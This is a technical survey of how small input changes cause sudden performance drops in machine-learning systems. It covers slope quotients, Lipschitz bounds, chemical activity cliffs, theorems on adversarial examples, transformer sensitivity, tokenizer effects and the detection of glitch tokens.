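# Predicting and finding sudden performance drops in machine-learning systems after small input changes

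## What a performance cliff is and how to measure one

A performance cliff is a place where a small, specified change to a machine-learning system's input produces a large change in its output, or where the system's average performance drops sharply over a short range of some input scale. Software testers, chemists and machine-learning researchers have all studied cliffs, mostly under different names. The simplest case is a flip, which is a change in the final output for one input, such as a different class or answer, or a fail instead of a pass.

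*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from school arithmetic. Someone buys four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5 each, for a total of $22. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, answered correctly when the question asked for the total amount spent on fruit at those prices "apiece". It answered incorrectly when the question, with the same numbers, opened with "Suppose apples cost $3 each" and asked what the total would come to. Thakur and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always takes its highest-scoring next word, so random sampling should not explain the difference. However, they asked each version only once. A stricter test would also measure the noise floor, the rate at which outputs differ when the same input is repeated.

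### Distances, slopes and boundaries

Before counting flips, a tester has to define which changes are small. An input's perturbation set is the collection of changed versions that meet this definition. For numerical inputs, it is usually every point within some distance ε of the original. For text, it is more often defined by a list of permitted edits. The two apple questions are close in meaning but share few words, so turning one into the other takes many letter changes. They belong to the perturbation set only because a second language model judged that the rewording kept the answer, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human has checked those judgements. Much smaller changes can also cause flips. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) reports cases from a multiple-choice science test in which a doubled space or a typo in the question moved a model from the right answer to a wrong one, even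 though the answer choices were unchanged.

Measuring a cliff takes two distances, one between inputs and one between outputs. For a system f and two inputs a and b, the slope quotient is

Q(a, b) = d_out(f(a), f(b)) / d_in(a, b)

A large value means that nearby inputs lead to distant outputs. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019) brought this quantity into software testing as the program difference quotient in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*. They define the program derivative at an input *a* as the quotient between *a* and the nearest other input, by analogy with the derivative in calculus. But they note that the nearest neighbour can be ill-defined in complex input spaces, and that several directions of change may be of interest. The plain quotient works for any pair of inputs, so it may suit search algorithms better.

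Programs take and return many kinds of data, so Feldt and Dobslaw propose a general-purpose distance based on file compression. If C(x) is the compressed length of x, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

A compression-based distance is near 0 for two almost identical strings and near 1 for unrelated ones. One test used a small program that adds two numbers and rejects negative inputs and any value of 6 or more. Plotting the output distance divided by the input distance over a grid of inputs showed the program's boundaries without access to its code, and the same plot for a faulty version looked clearly different. But compression compares how strings look, so it puts "22" close to "23" and far from "twenty-two", when an arithmetic test needs the opposite. A tester who knows what the outputs mean should choose a distance that reflects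 their meaning. When outputs are scored as right or wrong, the usual distance is 0 if the two outputs agree and 1 if they differ.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest upper bound on the ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. The global constant covers all inputs, and a local constant covers only those in a stated region. A low constant guarantees that outputs never change quickly over the inputs it covers, but a high one shows only that they change quickly somewhere.

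Classifiers need a few more terms:

- The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the system changes from one output to another.
- The margin of an input is the lead of the top-scoring output over the second, in scores or probabilities.
- A boundary pair consists of two very similar inputs, of which the system handles one correctly and the other wrongly.
- An adversarial example is an input altered by a small change that someone chose in order to make the model err. An accidental typo can cause the same error, but nobody selected it for that purpose.

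### Steep scores, jumps and falling averages

People use the word "cliff" for three different things, and a simple loan model separates them. Suppose a lender describes each applicant by one number x between 0 and 1, computes the score

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(x − 0.5)))

and approves the loan when p is at least 0.5. An applicant at x = 0.49 scores about 0.45 and one at x = 0.51 scores about 0.55. The score has risen by a tenth, while the decision has gone from refusal to approval. Counting refusal as 0 and approval as 1, the slope quotients for this pair and two others are as follows.

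| Applicants compared | Gap in x | Slope quotient of the score | Slope quotient of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.002 | 5.0 | 500 |

The score is steep but continuous. Its quotient never exceeds 5, the slope of the curve at x = 0.5, so 5 is its global Lipschitz constant. Between x = 0.8 and x = 1, the local constant is only about 0.05. The decision's quotient, however, grows without limit as the two applicants move closer together, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists for any region that contains the boundary. The threshold creates this jump, and would do so even if the score changed gradually. Picking the top score among many classes also creates jumps, as does choosing a language model's next word.

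For the smooth part of the system, the margin and the Lipschitz constant give a distance the input can move without changing the decision. At x = 0.6, the probabilities of approval and refusal are 0.88 and 0.12, a margin of 0.76. The two probabilities move in opposite directions, each by at most 5 per unit of x, so the margin can shrink by at most 10 per unit. The applicant therefore stays approved if x falls by less than 0.076. The true distance to the boundary is 0.1, so the estimate is conservative.

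Text edits cannot be arbitrarily small. If the tester counts edits in characters and scores outputs as same (0) or different (1), the slope quotient cannot exceed 1. The steepest possible cliff is therefore a single-character edit that changes the output.

A curve of average accuracy can look quite unlike a model's behaviour on any single input. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as noise increases from 0 to 1, and each answer switches from right to wrong at its own noise level. If those levels are evenly spread, accuracy falls by one percentage point for each 0.01 increase in noise, so the curve has no cliff even though every question has one. If 60 of the levels lie between 0.40 and 0.42, accuracy falls by 60 percentage points over that range.

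Mean accuracy can also stay flat while individual answers change, so a tester who looks only at the mean can miss an edit's effect. Tran swapped easily confused words in the test questions and found a net change in accuracy near zero on every model. About fifty answers per model had changed, but roughly as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### Cliffs that belong to the world

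Some cliffs are facts about the world, and a good model ought to reproduce them. They differ from the examples so far, in which the system changes where its subject matter does not, or changes because a lender decided it should. The best-studied case comes from drug discovery, where chemists call two molecules an "activity cliff" if they have nearly identical structures but very different potency against the same biological target. Replacing a single atom can be enough to cause such a difference.

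van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, built the main benchmark. They tested 24 machine-learning methods on potency data for 30 targets, mostly proteins such as receptors and enzymes. A pair counts as a cliff if the molecules are at least 90% similar on one of three measures (shared substructures, shared core, or the text string that encodes the molecule) and their potencies differ more than tenfold. This is a slope quotient in chemical dress. The distance is at most 0.1 and the difference in potency exceeds one unit on a logarithmic scale, so the quotient exceeds 10.

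All the methods performed poorly on these compounds, but those using hand-built chemical descriptors did better than neural networks that worked directly from molecular graphs or strings. The three researchers later found a software bug that had affected the split between training and test data, so they retrained the models and published new figures in *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"* (2023). Compounds in at least one cliff pair make up between 9% and 54% of each dataset. A model's error on those compounds can exceed its overall error by up to 0.52 logarithmic units, about a factor of three in potency. The typical gap is much smaller, averaging 0.08 units for the best method, although it would be larger if the overall error didn't include the cliff compounds.

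Better models have not eliminated the difference in error between cliff compounds and other compounds. In *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026), Ben Hicham, Rittig and colleagues combined a pretrained model for tabular data with a learned description of each molecule. The combination was best, or statistically tied for best, on all 30 datasets. On 28 of them, its error on cliff compounds still differed significantly from its error on other compounds, and in most cases it was higher.

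One plausible cause is smoothness. If a model's slope quotient never exceeds L, its predictions for two molecules at distance d differ by at most L × d. Suppose the true potencies differ by 1 logarithmic unit, the distance is 0.1 and L is 4. The predictions then differ by at most 0.4, so the two errors add up to at least 0.6 and at least one is 0.3 or more, whatever the training data. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, argue that neural networks on molecular graphs have this problem in practice. Such networks tend to learn smooth functions and repeatedly mix information between neighbouring atoms, which dilutes the effect of changing one atom. When they trained networks to push cliff pairs apart in the networks' internal representations, the separation improved markedly, but the potency predictions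 did not clearly become more accurate. Smoothness in the internal representation is thus at most part of the explanation, and van Tilborg and colleagues say their analysis could not identify the mechanism.

Because some steep slopes are correct, a tester needs a written statement of which input changes should alter the output and which should not, rather than a goal of reducing every slope. In the apple question, changing the price should change the answer, but rephrasing the question should not. In the loan model, the reversal at x = 0.5 is the lender's policy, but a reversal caused by the spelling of the applicant's street would be a fault. A system can fail by changing its output when it should not, or by keeping it the same when it should change. Fewer experiments test edits that should change the answer than test harmless ones.

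Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, make the same distinction for ordinary software, between expected boundaries, which follow from the specification, and actual boundaries, which arise from the code. They define boundary testing as checking whether the two coincide. Their example is the date library of the Julia programming language, which reports a latest possible date about 252 trillion years from now but accepted the following day as valid. When they kept 31 December and raised the year by one, the library returned a date with the day 28 and no error message. A tester can use the slope quotient to help find such places, but not to determine whether the code or the specification is at fault. Dobslaw and colleagues note that a mismatch sometimes means the tester's idea of the boundary needs revising.

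### Four levels of prediction

Predicting a cliff means saying something about it before running the system on the changed input, while finding one means running the system and looking at the result. Claims that cliffs are or are not predictable are often about different things, so it helps to sort them into four levels.

| Level | What the prediction states | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Cliffs occur somewhere in the system | The lender refuses at x = 0 and approves at x = 1, so the decision changes in between |
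| 2. Frequency | How common flips are, for a stated population and perturbation set | If applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a shift of up to 0.02 can flip about 4% of them |
| 3. Ranking | Which inputs are most at risk | Applicants with the smallest margin come first |
| 4. Location | The exact point or change at which the output flips | x = 0.5 |

The loan model allows all four because its formula fits on one line. With larger systems, success at one level is little evidence of success at the next. The rewording experiments illustrate this for frequency. Thakur and colleagues compared 32 kinds of rewording on eight open-weight models. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, and adding whitespace did the same to 11.7%. The models largely agreed on which kinds did the most damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.77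 between pairs of models. Someone who had measured these rates on one model could therefore make a fair guess at the order for another, but couldn't tell from the rates whether Qwen3-8B would get the apples problem wrong.

In chemistry, it can be easier to rank the positions on a molecule by how prone they are to cliffs than to predict which modification to make there. Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, analysed 25 million pairs of closely related molecules across 50 targets. His model ranked the most cliff-prone position first in 53% of cases, compared with 27% for a random order. He estimated that this would save a chemist about a third of the first round of experiments. For choosing the modification, predictions from structure alone had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the measured outcomes. On molecules with unfamiliar cores, the correlation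 fell to −0.31, which is worse than guessing.

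## What general theorems say about where cliffs lie

Mathematicians have proved many results about small input changes that alter a model's output. Most show only that an error exists near some input or near most inputs, which are the first two levels of prediction. Different results attribute these errors to the number of input dimensions, the data, the size of the network or the solutions that training tends to find. A tester needs to know the assumptions behind each explanation, because real systems violate several of them.

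### Many small changes that add up

The oldest explanation uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number x_i by a weight w_i, adds the products and a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total. Suppose an attacker may change every input number by at most e. The largest possible effect comes from raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, or the reverse. The score then moves by

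e × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|)

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin point out in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that if the average weight stays the same, this sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528. With an average weight of 0.01, shifting every pixel value by one shade out of 255 moves the score by about 5.9. If the shifts have random signs, their effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015.

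For a linear model, this account reaches all four levels. An input with score s lies exactly |s| / Σ|w_i| from the boundary, measured by the largest change to any one coordinate, and the signs of the weights give the direction. Smooth functions respond almost linearly to small enough changes, so an attacker can use a deep network's gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input number) in place of the weights. The gradient differs between networks and between inputs, so someone has to compute it on the actual system, which is search rather than prediction.

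The argument also assumes that the weights don't shrink as dimensions are added. If an engineer enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a block of four, a classifier could give each copy a quarter of the original weight, keeping the sum of the weights the same. A larger input therefore does not by itself make a linear classifier more fragile.

### Why random noise misses the worst direction

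The same geometry explains why a system can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny directed change. If an input lies at distance m from a flat boundary, the shortest way across is a step of length m at right angles to the boundary. A step of length r in a random direction typically moves the input only about r/√d towards the boundary or away from it, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is because the squares of a random unit vector's d components add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, and the component at right angles to the boundary is typically about 1/√d. To cover the distance m, r therefore has to be about m√d. For the colour image, √150,528 is about 388, so random noise must be about 388 times larger than the directed change.

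Some random steps move farther toward the boundary than a typical one. In high dimension d, the component of a random unit vector along any fixed direction is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The probability that a random step of length r crosses a flat boundary at distance m is therefore roughly the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds m√d / r.

| Length of the random step, in multiples of m | Chance of crossing the boundary |
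|---|---|
| 388 | 16% |
| 194 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.005% |
| 50 | about 4 in 10^15 |

A tester who tried a million random steps, each 50 times the necessary length, would almost certainly find no cliff. Bastounis and colleagues report a proof of the √d ratio for linear and quadratic classifiers and conclude that purely random attacks are not a sufficient stress test.

The calculation assumes a flat boundary and noise that is equally likely in every direction. It is little help in predicting the effects of a short list of text edits, where trials aren't spread across a vast number of directions that are useless for finding errors. In the rewording experiments by Thakur and colleagues, even added whitespace flipped many correct answers, although no one had chosen the spaces to cause errors.

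### Crowding near the boundary

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all the volume lies close to any region that fills half the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate it with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, where the class depends on whether the first coordinate is positive or negative. The average square of the first coordinate is 1/d, so at most a fraction 1/√d of the points have a first coordinate more than 1/d^(1/4) from zero, where the class changes. With d = 150,528, more than 99.7% of the points have a first coordinate within 0.051 of zero.

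Shafahi and colleagues extended this reasoning in 2019 to almost any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate their theorem with a correction. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every image is a point in a cube with d dimensions. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then an image drawn from that class is either misclassified already or has a flip within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

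1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube, and U = 1 if the class is spread evenly. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. For comparison, the longest diagonal of the cube for a 224 × 224 colour image is 388. This is a level-2 prediction, and it is strong if U is small.

Real images are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images of each class at several resolutions and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. For 30 classes of food photographs at 96 × 96 pixels, their average figure implies that U is above 10^27,000. The formula then gives no guarantee for ε below about 141, in a cube whose longest diagonal is 166. These volumes are rough, because the researchers needed at least 30,000 images per class and made most of them by altering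 existing photographs. But the box should overstate the space those images occupy, so a tighter fit would weaken the guarantee further.

Pal and colleagues had already shown that a robust classifier can exist only if there is such crowding of each class into a tiny volume. Crowding is sufficient only if the classes are also well separated, which nobody knows how to check for real images. Because theory leaves both outcomes open, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They measured the smallest mean squared pixel change that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The required change fell as resolution rose. For one network that sorted vegetable seeds and compressed each image first as a defence, it fell from 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.63 × 10⁻⁶.

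That figure is an average per pixel value, and the larger images had 39 times as many values. They were "easier to attack" in the sense that the change was harder to see, although the total Euclidean distance to the error, which ε measures, roughly tripled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and data or from the design of the networks.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

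Other proofs assume that the network's weights are random, as they are before training, and assume nothing about how the data are distributed. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that nearby flips exist for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, which apply the same small filter at every position. The proof covers networks of any fixed depth, with no limit on their width, but it doesn't show how to find the flip.

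*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a method for finding a cliff and a shorter distance to it. It shows that for a given input x, a single step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with probability at least 95% over the random weights. If most of the values in x are not close to zero, the step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√N, where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector and N is the number of values in it. For a colour image, that is a fraction of a percent of ‖x‖, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify.

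The core of the proof is short. With high probability, three things hold:

- The network's output at the starting point is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient there has length at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

The slope therefore stays above 2C/3 along the path. Following the gradient for a length of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output crosses zero. A large slope and a small starting value are enough for a flip, as long as the slope stays large.

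The main weakness for a tester is that Daniely and Mehalel's theorem assumes random weights, which training changes. The theorem is also limited to networks with smooth activation functions, a fixed depth and a width that does not increase too much from one layer to the next. In addition, the number of values at each image position must exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour image has only three values per position, and the logarithm for a 224 × 224 image is about 11, so the theorem may not cover ordinary photographs unless the constant is small.

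### The cost of a smooth fit

The law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021, connects steep slopes to the size of the model. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states it as follows. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions, with an error smaller than the noise by an amount ε. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

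ε × √(nd / p)

A model with a Lipschitz constant of ordinary size needs about n × d parameters, even though far fewer would be enough to fit the same points with a less smooth function. This is because a smooth function in high dimension takes almost the same value on most of the data, so any one such function is very unlikely to match random errors in the labels. Only a very large family of functions is likely to contain one that does, and the size of the family depends on the number of parameters, p.

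For a million colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, nd is about 150 billion. A network with 25 million parameters would therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 78ε, ignoring constant factors. This is a level-1 prediction, because one steep spot in an unused part of the input space would satisfy the law. The law also gives only a necessary condition for smoothness, so a network with 150 billion parameters can still be steep.

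The law depends on several conditions:

- **Noise in the labels.** The model has to fit its training data more closely than the noise allows an honest rule to do.
- **Spread of the data.** The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that smooth functions hardly vary over most of them. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a version without this condition, in which the bound grows as n^(1/d). For the million images that is 1.0001, which is hardly a constraint.
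- **Limited weights.** *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit for networks with two layers. With three layers the limit is necessary, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with unlimited weights that violate the law.

The law also applies to a continuous score, not to the decision made from it. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a related result for classifiers. A classifier that fits its training data well with fewer than about nd parameters must have either a score with a large Lipschitz constant or low-confidence predictions.

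### Non-robust features and superposition

The accounts so far treat the network as a function to be measured from outside, while two others concern what it has learned. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) cites the experiment that made this idea persuasive. The experimenters altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, then trained a network on these images with the wrong class as the label. The trained network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have carried information useful for the task.

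If that account is right, accurate models trained on similar data should share some weak spots. An input change that flips one model's output would then be worth trying on another, but the account does not identify such changes in advance.

Gorton and Lewis favour a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm if few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Their small effects add up as in the linear argument, but across features instead of pixels. If 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, each adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 0.5.

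Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable to attack, using toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. They trained 30 networks on data with different proportions of active features, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Attacks could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network arranges features in opposite pairs. When they trained the networks on attacked inputs, both vulnerability and superposition fell. These networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so how features overlap seems to matter as well as how much they overlap.

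In a real network, the link between superposition and robustness has been tested in only one direction, by varying robustness and measuring superposition. Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They measured superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activity down into separate features) could reconstruct each version's internal activity. Reconstruction was better for the robust versions, which suggests less superposition. In the deepest layer, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, though it might do that for other reasons. Nobody has a way to change the superposition in a real network without changing anything else. The experiments support superposition as one cause, but they don't show how much of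 the problem it explains.

### Transformers and attention

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and update each token's representation by self-attention. Self-attention takes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on products of their representations. These products make the slope grow with the size of the inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports Kim and colleagues' proof that standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

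For example, if three tokens are represented by the single numbers 0, s and −s, and every weight matrix is 1, the output at the first token changes at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3 per unit change in that token. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that real inputs are bounded, because a model has a finite set of possible inputs. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a proof that the constant scales with the square root of the number of tokens, so the bound for 10,000 tokens is about ten times the bound for 100. Designers can also control the constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that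 a modified attention step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when all its inputs have unit length.

Bounds of this kind depend on worst cases that a given input may never approach. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that accounts for how a model distributes its attention, and finds it considerably tighter than earlier bounds on 5,000 images. Computing this bound again requires running the model. Text adds a further difficulty, because replacing a token makes its representation jump, so even a moderate slope can allow a large change in output.

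### Tasks in which every token matters

Research on what transformers learn has produced a more useful prediction. It concerns the average sensitivity of a task, which is the number of single-bit changes that alter the right answer, averaged over all inputs of a given length. Three tasks on strings of 101 bits cover the range:

| Task | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of ones even? | 101 |
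| Majority: are there more ones than zeros? | about 8 |
| First: what is the first bit? | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin argued in 2024 that transformers have trouble learning tasks whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to length. A transformer that computes such a task is highly sensitive to small changes in its parameters, so those parameters lie in a sharp, narrow minimum of the training loss that training is unlikely to find. Parameters that compute parity, one such task, do exist, but they are hard to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) develops the same link between sensitive functions and sharp curvature.

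Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replaced the average with a count of the inputs on which no single-bit change alters the output. They proved that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random parameters almost surely has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs, where N is the input length, D the width and L the number of layers. Parity has no such inputs, so these transformers almost surely fail to compute it for long inputs.

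The first-bit task has none either, yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. The difference arises because the theorem holds only for inputs that are "long enough". For a model with 4 layers and a width of 256, the exponent is about 27. At length 100 the formula would require about 10^54 inputs, but only about 10^30 strings of that length exist. The theorem therefore cannot apply to such a model below a length of roughly 200, and it may require much longer inputs. The proof also covers only random parameters, although in the experiments the tendency towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

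Noisy training data can make the problem worse. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied transformers trained on inputs that contained random errors, with labels that followed the true rule. The rule that best predicts the labels from noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true one, and the transformers learned that less sensitive rule.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with experiments on 19 tasks. The sensitivity theory applied to nine of the tasks, classing parity as hard and the other eight as not hard. Parity was hard for small transformers trained on it, for small transformers tested on longer inputs than they had seen, and for pretrained language models answering without intermediate reasoning. The "not hard" predictions were much less reliable. Language models were given seven of the nine tasks, and the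 theory matched the results on only two. The failures it did not predict included majority, looking up an item by its position, and binary addition. High sensitivity is thus a reason to expect failure, but a model can't be expected to succeed at a task just because the task has low sensitivity.

One hard task is weak evidence for a general rule. The theory covers only yes-or-no functions of bits, with all inputs equally likely, and only a single pass through the model. Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main tests because a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation.

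Within those limits, a tester can use the prediction to choose tasks, such as checksums, odd-or-even counts and other questions in which changing any one token changes the right answer. The prediction also indicates that a model with low sensitivity will tend to keep its answer when the right answer changes. If a one-bit edit to a parity question leaves the model's yes or no unchanged, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. The tester has then found a boundary pair and can tell which answer is wrong from the task's definition alone.

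### Is a nearby error inevitable, and does that locate it?

Researchers who reject the claim that cliffs are inevitable have three main replies. One is that the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues counts any change of prediction as an error, so it applies even to a perfect classifier, whose prediction changes only when the true class does. In the sphere example, a point that crosses the boundary has changed class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues answer that a very small change to a real image almost never alters its true class. This is reasonable for photographs but false for the activity cliffs of drug discovery.

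Another reply, from Pal and colleagues, is that a robust classifier is possible when classes are compact and well separated. Classes of real images appear to be at least compact. The last reply is that stable networks can exist where unstable ones do. Bastounis and colleagues describe a proof that, on certain well-separated data, every accurate network of a given size is vulnerable but a larger network is both accurate and stable, so the vulnerability there comes from the choice of network. But training may not find the stable network, and the survey still presents the general theory as a plausible explanation of the failures seen in practice.

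The accounts also differ on whether a larger network would help. The concentration-of-measure argument applies to every classifier, so if its assumptions hold, extra parameters cannot remove the problem. Under the law of robustness, a smooth network needs extra parameters. On the superposition account, more dimensions should help if the number of features stays fixed. If the fragile patterns belong to the data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, a larger network may learn them better. These explanations can each be partly true, and the experiments described here do not separate their contributions.

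Even if a general theorem's assumptions hold exactly, it does not show where a particular system fails. "Most inputs have an error within distance ε" is a statement about volumes, proved without examining any particular system's boundary, so it can hold equally for two classifiers whose errors lie in entirely different places. Knowing the weights approximately may not help either. Bastounis and colleagues cite a proof that, for some data, robust and fragile networks with perfect accuracy can have almost identical parameters. Testers therefore have to examine the exact system, and even with full access to it, checking exactly whether a small region contains a flip is computationally hard in general.

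## Finding the hard thresholds in a system's design

A tester can find some of a system's sudden performance drops without running a test, by reading its design. When software picks the highest score, keeps the best few items, compares a number with a limit or splits text by fixed rules, a small input change can switch it from one discrete choice to another. The documentation and code usually show where these choices occur.

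Many of the choices depend on comparing two scores, or one score with a fixed limit. If an input change moves each score by at most e, two scores can swap places only when the gap between them is 2e or less, and a score can cross a fixed limit only when it lies within e of that limit. A tester therefore knows which internal number to watch and the value at which the choice switches. Finding text edits that push the number past that value usually requires running the component that computes it, but this often takes far less computation than running the whole system.

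A switched choice does not always change the final answer. A tester can check by keeping the input fixed, making the system take the other branch, and comparing the two outputs.

### Splitting text into tokens

Before a language model runs, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of merge rules. A changed letter or an added space can prevent a merge, which may change how the surrounding pieces group. The model looks up a separate learned vector for each token number, so a barely visible edit can replace several of its inputs.

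Spaces are a common trigger. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes vocabularies that list the same word under two different numbers, one with a leading space and one without. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that prompts differing only by up to two extra spaces at the start or end produced very different documents. The end of a prompt also forces a token boundary. If the prompt ends partway through what would normally be a single token, the model has to continue from a split that was rare in its training data. According to *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), this happens often in languages that do not reliably put spaces between words, and it makes the continuation significantly worse.

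The choice of tokenizer affects how much a typo reduces accuracy. In *TokSuite* (2025), the loss of accuracy from English spelling errors ranged from 0.06 with the ByT5 tokenizer, which reads single bytes, to 0.24 with the Tekken tokenizer. English grammatical errors, such as a wrong preposition, tend to change token boundaries less, and they reduce accuracy less. Accuracy can also drop when token boundaries stay the same. One small change made 6 of 14 models fail even though each version of the word had its own token.

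Tokenizers are fast and deterministic, so a tester can run thousands of edits through one without running the model. The tester can then take edits of equal size, such as one changed letter, and compare those that regroup several tokens with those that replace only one. If the regrouping edits change the model's answer more often, tokenization is a likely cause.

### Predicting glitch tokens from the weights

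Developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. Some tokens then rarely appear in training, and a prompt containing one can make the model produce nonsense or an unrelated word. Researchers call these tokens glitch tokens. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed that a model's weights can predict which tokens will misbehave. Their method has three steps:

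1. Remove the tokens that ordinary text never produces. To find them, convert each token to text, tokenise that text again and see whether the same token comes back.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look.
3. Prompt the model to repeat each token in the top 2% of the ranking. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% under every prompt.

The ranking depends on how training treats unused tokens. A token's input vector normally changes only when the token appears, apart from weight decay, a routine that shrinks weights towards zero. A very short input vector is therefore a sign of a rare token. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, and for these Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused. If u is that average and E is the vector of the token in question, the score is the cosine distance

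C = 1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ ‖u‖)

Training pushes the output vectors of tokens that are never the right answer in much the same direction, so a token whose output vector is close to theirs may be another such token.

Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7 7B, a model whose training data is public. They prompted it with all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 (0.4%) failed. The 993 tokens that the method flagged as most suspicious, 2% of the total, included 175 of those failures, or 92%. About 18% of the flagged tokens failed.

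In other models, the share of flagged tokens that failed ranged from 0.5% in Jamba v0.1 to 83% in Qwen1.5 32B. The method always tests the top 2% of its ranking, so a model with few bad tokens will have a low share even if the ranking is good. The method predicts which tokens a model is likely to mishandle, but not what the model will produce instead. It also requires access to the weights. For closed models, Land and Bartolo tested suspect tokens from open models with the same or a related tokenizer, and found that OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

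Newer models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token of ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each model failed to repeat, spell or count the characters of between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens in its vocabulary. This definition of a glitch token is broad, since a model can be bad at counting letters for other reasons. On repetition alone, the models failed on between 7% and 10% of their tokens. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1%, but their test was much stricter, so the figures do not show that the problem has grown. For closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, *GlitchPatch* cites only user reports.

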